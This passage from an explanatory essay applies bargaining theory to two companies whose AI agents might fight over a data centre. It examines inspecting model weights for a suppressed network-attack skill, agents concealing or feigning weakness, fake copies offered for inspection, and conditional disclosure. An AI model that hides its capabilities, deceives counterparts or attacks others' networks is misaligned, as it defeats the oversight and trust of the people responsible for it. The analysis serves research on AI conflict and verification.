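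Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel explain that more information also can't hurt in zero-sum games, where one side's gain always equals the other's loss. Bargaining over the data centre isn't zero-sum, because a fight wastes value that both sides could have kept. But once that value is lost, deciding who wins is close to zero-sum, and knowing A's methods should help B defend itself. Lindsey (2018) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that an uninformed opponent may choose a poor military strategy. So an inspection could be worth more than the 0.06 from making a better offer.

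If B looks only at behaviour, it may also encourage A to restore the skill. When the companies settle in the middle of the bargaining range, restoring the skill before the talks leaves each of them 0.05 worse off on average than settling without restoring it. But A will leave the skill unused only if B takes the latent ability into account, so both companies benefit when B reads the weights correctly.

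### Why AI strength is hard to measure

Goldstein gives seven reasons why AI strength is unusually hard to estimate. Test scores are difficult to interpret, and AI systems can behave unexpectedly outside tests. Their plans emerge from training instead of explicit programming, so people have little insight into how they will pursue a goal. A conflict might take place largely through computer networks, where there is little experience to learn from. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, they have different physical vulnerabilities, and AIs may make decisions far faster. States, by contrast, often know how much a rival has invested in each kind of weapon and how it fought before.

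Physical differences and speed matter less when both sides are AIs, and access to the weights could reduce some of the other difficulties. B's side could run a copy of A against its own agent in a replica of the data centre, then fine-tune the copy and repeat the contest. A useful estimate needs at least 40 fights, which would be a long history of war between states but might take only computing time here. The replica would still have to include A's tools and working conditions, and A might behave differently in a real fight.

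Goldstein recognises that difficulty in measuring doesn't by itself cause disagreement, since both sides might make the same mistake. But bluffing may be more effective when nobody has a firm estimate to check it against. Shared results from the replica would give the two companies such an estimate, if both accepted the test as fair.

### What chips and data would add

Suppose B has inspected the weights and is convinced that A has the network skill, but thinks it equally likely that A's side could restore the skill at a cost of 0.1 or could not restore it. A's reservation value is then either 0.44 or 0.3. B's best offer is 0.44, which lets it keep 0.56. If B could find out which case it faced, it would keep 0.56 half the time and 0.7 the other half, an average of 0.63. With these numbers, checking A's resources is worth 0.07, slightly more than the 0.06 from inspecting the weights in the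 earlier example.

B doesn't need to inspect the weights if it first learns that A's side can't restore any skill in time, because A's reservation value is then 0.3 with or without the latent skill. To find out whether A's side can restore a skill in time, B would look at that side's chips, contracts and any training data, such as worked examples of network attacks or simulated networks for practice.

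Chip counts are the closest equivalent to the military spending records that Goldstein describes for states. They can also help B forecast how A might improve through new training, since models tend to make fewer prediction errors as developers use more compute and data. But Goldstein notes that particular abilities have sometimes appeared suddenly, so B can't use a steady trend in general performance to predict when A will acquire a specific skill.

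A resource check has little value if restoring the skill takes almost no data or computing power. Oak needed one relevant example, and Che and colleagues never used more than 128. B couldn't rule out that A's side had a single solution saved on a laptop or could rent a chip for a few hours. But if the skill needed something like the 100,000 chip-hours of practice in Khatri and colleagues' longest run, A's side would find it much harder to hide its preparations.

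B's inspector can fine-tune a copy of A to estimate how easily A's side could restore its ability to attack networks. If the copy learns to do so after one example, B should assume that A's side can restore the skill whenever it controls the weights. If the copy still fails after thousands of practice attempts, B should find out whether A's side has enough chips to train it for longer, although A's developer may know a quicker way to restore the skill.

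## Incentives to reveal or hide latent capability

B's inspector can fine-tune a copy of A only if A's side hands one over. A's side might offer the weights unprompted, refuse to show them, or never raise the subject. B can learn something from this choice, because A's side will choose whatever gets it the best terms.

### The unravelling argument

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer. The salesman can withhold a fact but can't misstate it, because a demonstration would expose the lie or the law forbids it. If showing the facts costs nothing and the buyer can tell when one is missing, the buyer should assume that anything withheld is very bad. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year, and the process is now called unravelling.

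Suppose A's chance of winning a fight for the data centre is 0.4 (ordinary), 0.55 (middling) or 0.7 (strong). A's side knows which it is and can prove it without giving anything up. B thinks all three are equally likely. The companies settle in the middle of the bargaining range, so A's share equals B's estimate of A's chance of winning.

- If nobody offered proof, B would use the average, 0.55. A strong A can get 0.7 by proving its strength, so it does.
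- B now knows that a silent A is ordinary or middling, and its estimate falls to 0.475. A middling A can get 0.55 with proof, so it also comes forward.
- Only an ordinary A has no reason to offer proof, so B treats silence as 0.4.

B would then learn as much from a refusal as from an inspection. But this depends on conditions that often fail.

### When silence stops meaning weakness

The strong A revealed its strength because it gained from being believed. It gains nothing if B makes a final offer and can push A down to its reservation value. Once a strong A proves its strength, B offers 0.6, exactly what A would expect from fighting. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies this kind of bargain. In one example, a buyer could prove how much she values a product but doesn't, because the seller would then charge her that amount.

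A vague proof can serve A better than an exact one. Suppose A can prove only that it is "not ordinary". A is then equally likely to be middling or strong. If B offers 0.6, either type accepts and B keeps 0.4. If B offers 0.45, a middling A accepts but a strong A fights, and B gets 0.375 on average. B therefore offers 0.6, and a middling A gets 0.15 more than if it had proved its exact strength.

Ali and colleagues show that almost any average result a disclosure rule could produce in such bargains can also arise when the informed side chooses freely what to reveal. That side may disclose everything or nothing, so B can't interpret silence without knowing which pattern A's side is following.

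Unravelling can also stop because B has only a few possible responses. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, give the example of a buyer who can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. A seller whose quality is slightly below the standard for the add-on can hide among better sellers, who make the same sale either way. If the data centre has four halls and the companies round A's share to the nearest whole hall, an ordinary and a middling A both get two, so the middling A has no reason to prove that it is middling.

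Offering proof may also reduce A's payoff, for example by using staff time or exposing trade secrets. Suppose the reduction is 0.09. A strong A still offers proof, because it gets 0.61 rather than the 0.6 it expects from a fight. A middling A would get 0.46 by offering proof, but it can get 0.475 by staying silent alongside the ordinary A. If B treated silence as worth only 0.4, the middling A would offer proof too, so B's reading of silence partly determines who stays silent. If the reduction is more than 0.1, even a strong A would rather fight than offer proof.

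B may also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. The AI negotiators in earlier experiments often made poor use of what they knew about the other side, so an agent bargaining for B might be less sceptical than Milgrom's buyer.

### An agent that does not know its own strength

Milgrom's salesman knows the product, but a developer that has never fine-tuned A on network attacks may not know A's latent capability in that area. A customer who rents A probably knows less. A is also unlikely to know, since an agent in ordinary use cannot examine its own weights.

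Ali and colleagues credit Ronald Dye with showing in 1985 that unravelling can fail when the informed side might have no evidence to show. Suppose there is a 50% chance that A's developer has tested A thoroughly, and B can't tell whether it has. Developers that found a strong or middling agent offer proof, while those that found an ordinary one or never ran the test stay silent. B then estimates a silent A at about 0.51, so an ordinary A gets that instead of 0.4 by looking like an untested one.

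If nobody has tested A, both companies share the same uncertainty, which is much less dangerous than one of them having private information. Suppose both think there is one chance in five that A has the network skill, and that the skill would appear by itself in a fight. Both then put A's chance of winning at 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46. B offers 0.36, A accepts, and B keeps 0.64. If A's side alone knew the truth, B would offer 0.3, fight one time in five, and average only 0.60. A's side averages 0.36 in both cases.

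A suppressed skill would not appear by itself, though. In the earlier calculation, an attempt to restore it cost 0.1 and added 0.24 to A's chance of winning on average. If there is only a one-in-five chance that the skill is there, the average gain falls to 0.048, which is less than the cost, so A's side wouldn't try. A's reservation value would stay at 0.3, as if the skill did not exist. A's side would try only if it put the chance above about 42%.

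This gives B a reason to keep an inspection report to itself. If B's inspector finds the skill and A's side hears about it, A's reservation value rises from 0.3 to 0.44. If B withholds the report, it knows something about A that A's side doesn't, which is the reverse of the usual problem. A's side should therefore test its own agent before letting anyone else do so.

### Feigning weakness

So far, a strong A has stayed silent only because it gained too little from proving its strength. Slantchev describes a case in which a strong party gains by looking weak.

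In autumn 1950, United Nations forces led by the United States were advancing into North Korea, and American officials had to judge whether China would intervene. They saw few of the preparations they expected from a country about to fight. In late November, the American command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced over 440,000 UN troops. But China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea. They hid by day, and any who had to march in daylight had orders to stand still when aircraft passed. The UN forces launched an offensive on 24 November, and a mass Chinese counter-attack defeated it.

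China had wanted to stop the Americans from unifying Korea, and a visible army might have done that without a battle. It had even softened its demands, indicating at one point that South Korean troops could cross into the North if American troops did not. Slantchev's explanation is that China needed to look strong to get a good settlement but would fight better if its opponent thought it weak.

In Slantchev's model, the informed party makes a demand. The opponent accepts or rejects it and, after rejecting, decides whether to prepare for the fight at some cost. Slantchev writes about states, but the same steps can describe a suppressed skill. Let A make the demand, and let B's preparation consist of disconnecting machines and repairing weak points in its network. Suppose preparation costs B 0.1 and A's chances of winning are:

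| | B unprepared | B prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Strong A | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Preparing is a waste against an ordinary A and worthwhile against a strong one. B should prepare if it thinks the chance of facing a strong A is above one in three. Suppose B starts out thinking that a strong and an ordinary A are equally likely. In the equilibrium Slantchev calls a feint, the two sides behave as follows:

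1. An ordinary A always demands 0.6.
2. A strong A demands 0.7 half the time and 0.6 the other half.
3. After a demand of 0.6, B puts the chance of a strong A at one in three. That isn't enough to make preparing worthwhile, and B accepts.
4. After a demand of 0.7, B knows that A is strong. It accepts two times in three, and otherwise prepares and fights.

The high demand is worth 2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.6 to a strong A, the same as the modest one. It offers a larger share but reveals A's strength, so B will be prepared for any fight that follows. An ordinary A benefits from B's uncertainty about which type is making a modest demand. If B were sure that only an ordinary A would make one, it would concede no more than 0.5.

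In this example the modest demand leads to peace. But if fighting does little damage and A would do well even against a prepared B, a strong A may prefer a fight to the modest share. It then makes the modest demand partly hoping that B will refuse and fight unprepared, which seems closer to what happened in Korea.

A larger advantage from surprise makes feints less common, because B becomes more willing to prepare as a precaution. If a strong A's chance against an unprepared B rose from 0.7 to 0.8, A would make the modest demand a quarter of the time instead of half. Feints become more common when preparing reduces B's payoff more. If the reduction were 0.12 instead of 0.1, a strong A would make the modest demand seven-eighths of the time.

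B therefore can't treat a modest demand, or silence about A's weights, as good evidence that A is weak. But Lindsey points out that the model gives a strong A no free and believable way to prove its strength. If showing its weights were a free and safe way to do so, a strong A could demand 0.7 and B would always accept. A would then have no reason to feign weakness in this model, since either demand in the feint gets it only 0.6.

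### Strength that shrinks once revealed

Sometimes one side can prove its strength without losing anything, and the proof settles the conflict. Lindsey gives an example from September 1862, when Confederate forces surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The garrison's commander, John Wilder, had already refused demands to surrender and had no reason to believe the latest claim of overwhelming force, so he asked to see the force for himself. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered without another battle.

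The Confederates lost little by showing Wilder their guns. Lindsey asks what happens when the other side can use the proof to fight better. Suppose A can attack the data centre along a route that both companies know about or a hidden one that only A's side understands. B can guard one route well, which halves A's chance of winning along it. If B leaves the known route unguarded, A wins there with probability 0.4. On the hidden route, A's unguarded chance may be 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and if A proves how good its hidden route is, the companies settle in the middle of the bargaining range.

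| A's hidden route | A's share if it proves this and settles | Value of a fight to A if B has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as good | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Equally good | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Half as good | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last column assumes that B guards each route half the time. A strong A then wins 60% of fights, compared with 40% if B knows which route to guard. It keeps its secret and fights, even though proving its strength would take no resources. A middling A proves its strength and settles. A weak A loses nothing by fighting and sometimes fights, because B may be guarding against an attack that A can't carry out. B could prevent these fights with a generous opening offer, but Lindsey finds that B won't make one when it thinks a strong opponent is unlikely enough.

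In this case, an A of middling strength shows its weights, while the strongest and the weakest may both refuse. This differs from the unravelling argument, in which the strongest disclose first and weaker ones follow.

Lindsey's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq expected a direct assault on Kuwait. American planners estimated that such an assault would cause about 10,000 casualties, which they considered too many, so they prepared a sweep through the desert to the west, with 3,000 to 5,000 expected casualties. They could easily have shown Iraq that the sweep was possible. Most of the satellite navigation receivers it relied on were commercial models, and Iraq could have tested the ground by driving a few vehicles into the desert. But if the planners had revealed the sweep, Iraq would have moved its troops.

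How much A could lose by revealing its skill depends on what the skill consists of. If A's advantage comes from a flaw in B's software that only A has noticed, B can repair the flaw as soon as it learns of it. If A is faster and more persistent than other agents, knowing this helps B less. A's side would have more to lose from an inspection that revealed how A attacks than from one that reported only how often it succeeds.

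### Inspection that hands over the capability

Giving an inspector A's weights differs from letting one tour an enrichment plant, because the inspector then has a copy of A, including whatever skill the weights hold, and could restore that skill for B's own use.

Suppose this would lower A's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5. If A hands over its weights and the companies settle in the middle, A gets 0.5. If A refuses and B won't offer enough without proof, A can fight and expect 0.6. A strong A would therefore refuse the inspection, even though both sides would prefer a settlement at 0.7 to a fight. B could also keep the copy for later disputes, so A's side might refuse even if the current dispute mattered little.

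B could also rehearse the negotiation against the copy thousands of times to find the lowest offer it accepts. Di Giovanni and Clifton raise this problem for agents that share their source code, since a counterpart may be able to read private information from the code without revealing any of its own.

None of this matters if A's developer has already published the weights, because a refusal then withholds nothing.

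### Disclosure with conditions attached

Di Giovanni and Clifton illustrate the danger of inspection with two countries on the verge of war, one of which has a strong army and a weak point. Inspectors who come to assess the army will also find the weak point, which their government could then attack. In the data-centre example, suppose A would lose 0.15 from such an attack. A strong A that let inspectors in and settled at 0.7 would be left with 0.55, less than the 0.6 it expects from fighting, so it keeps them out.

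Their remedy is to let each side disclose its strength conditionally. Each side hands its decisions to a program that can read the other side's program. A's program reveals A's strength only if B's program has already committed to using the information in an agreed way. Otherwise, A's program reveals nothing and punishes B.

Suppose B thinks there is a one-in-five chance that A is strong. B's program commits to offer 0.62 if A is strong and 0.32 if it is ordinary, and not to exploit any weak point. In either case, A gets 0.02 more than it would by fighting. B averages 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.62, compared with 0.60 if it made its best offer without knowing whether A is strong.

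Di Giovanni and Clifton prove a general version of this result. When both sides can make such commitments, they can reach any outcome that leaves each at least as well off as it could expect to be if the other punished it, including those in which nothing is wasted. Unconditional disclosure can't guarantee this, because one side may exploit what the other reveals.

If each program waits to see what the other would do, the two could go on checking each other forever. Di Giovanni and Clifton avoid this by giving each program a small probability of cooperating without checking, so the chain of checks eventually ends. A cheating program can exploit this slightly, gaining at most about 0.02 if the probability is 1% and the largest possible payoff is 1.

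They say that neither human institutions nor today's AI systems can make commitments of this kind. One idea is to separate the code for an agent's strategy from the code that holds its private information, and reveal only the strategy code. That would be difficult for a neural network, since the same weights may produce both its bargaining behaviour and its skill at attacking computer networks. They add that agents trained separately may not be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers cooperate.

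### Copies that inspect each other

Di Giovanni and Clifton also suggest that each agent could place a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside the box. They work out what each side has agreed to disclose and do, and report only that. If a copy tries to send out anything the other side has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

For the data centre, such a box could contain A's weights, B's inspector and enough chips to fine-tune a copy of A. The inspector could measure how quickly the network skill returns and report a single number, or only that A is "not ordinary". B would never possess the weights, but it could learn from even a short report which attack to prepare for. The agreed division would therefore have to become binding before B could act on the report.

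In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni discuss advanced AIs letting their counterparts examine copies of them. But an AI's side could supply a fake copy. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that an agent would have to show that the code it shared really governs its behaviour. *How could AIs see each other's source code?* describes showing this as a hard, unsolved problem.

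A neutral company could run A on its own servers and confirm that the file in use matches the file in the box, but it couldn't confirm that A's side has no other model. This is a bigger problem for claims of weakness than for claims of strength. If the box contains a model that is good at attacking networks, A's side evidently has access to one, whichever model is negotiating. (It might have borrowed the weights just for the inspection, so B would still have to ask who controls them.) If the box contains a weak model, A's side may still have a strong one that it didn't submit.

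Unravelling requires only strong systems to prove their capability, so a fake copy does limited damage to it. A promise not to restore a skill is much easier to undermine, because B can't rule out hidden copies.

### A model that leaves private information out

Conditional disclosure is a remedy for private information. DiGiovanni's 2026 bargaining model, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, sets private information aside and focuses on what agents do before they bargain.

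Before the bargaining phase, each agent can commit to limits on how it will bargain, such as never accepting less than half. It can also prepare, for example by developing better ways to commit, and open or close channels through which it learns about the other agent's commitments. The bargaining phase begins once each agent knows which program the other has chosen. A program might demand everything if it can prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half.

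An agent in this model may refuse information even though neither side has a hidden strength. DiGiovanni gives the example of an agent that can't yet commit to the program it wants. Its opponent might rush to commit to a high demand first, expecting it to adapt. The agent closes its channel to try to show that such a commitment can't influence it. This is risky because the opponent might do the same. B might likewise decline to look at A's weights to protect its bargaining position, since an inspection could also reveal what A has committed to.

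DiGiovanni gives safe Pareto improvements as an example of a measure that should look promising with or without private information. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before. Suppose the two companies agreed that, if talks failed, their agents would fight with the same odds but in a way that reduced each side's payoff by 0.05 instead of 0.1. If a fight occurred, each company would be 0.05 better off than under the original arrangement, whether A's chance of winning was 0.4 or 0.7.

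DiGiovanni expects private information to matter little for choosing such measures, but this isn't a result of the model. The expectation seems reasonable for measures that make a failed negotiation less destructive. It doesn't help B decide how much to offer, because the lowest share A would accept after such an agreement could still be 0.35 or 0.65.
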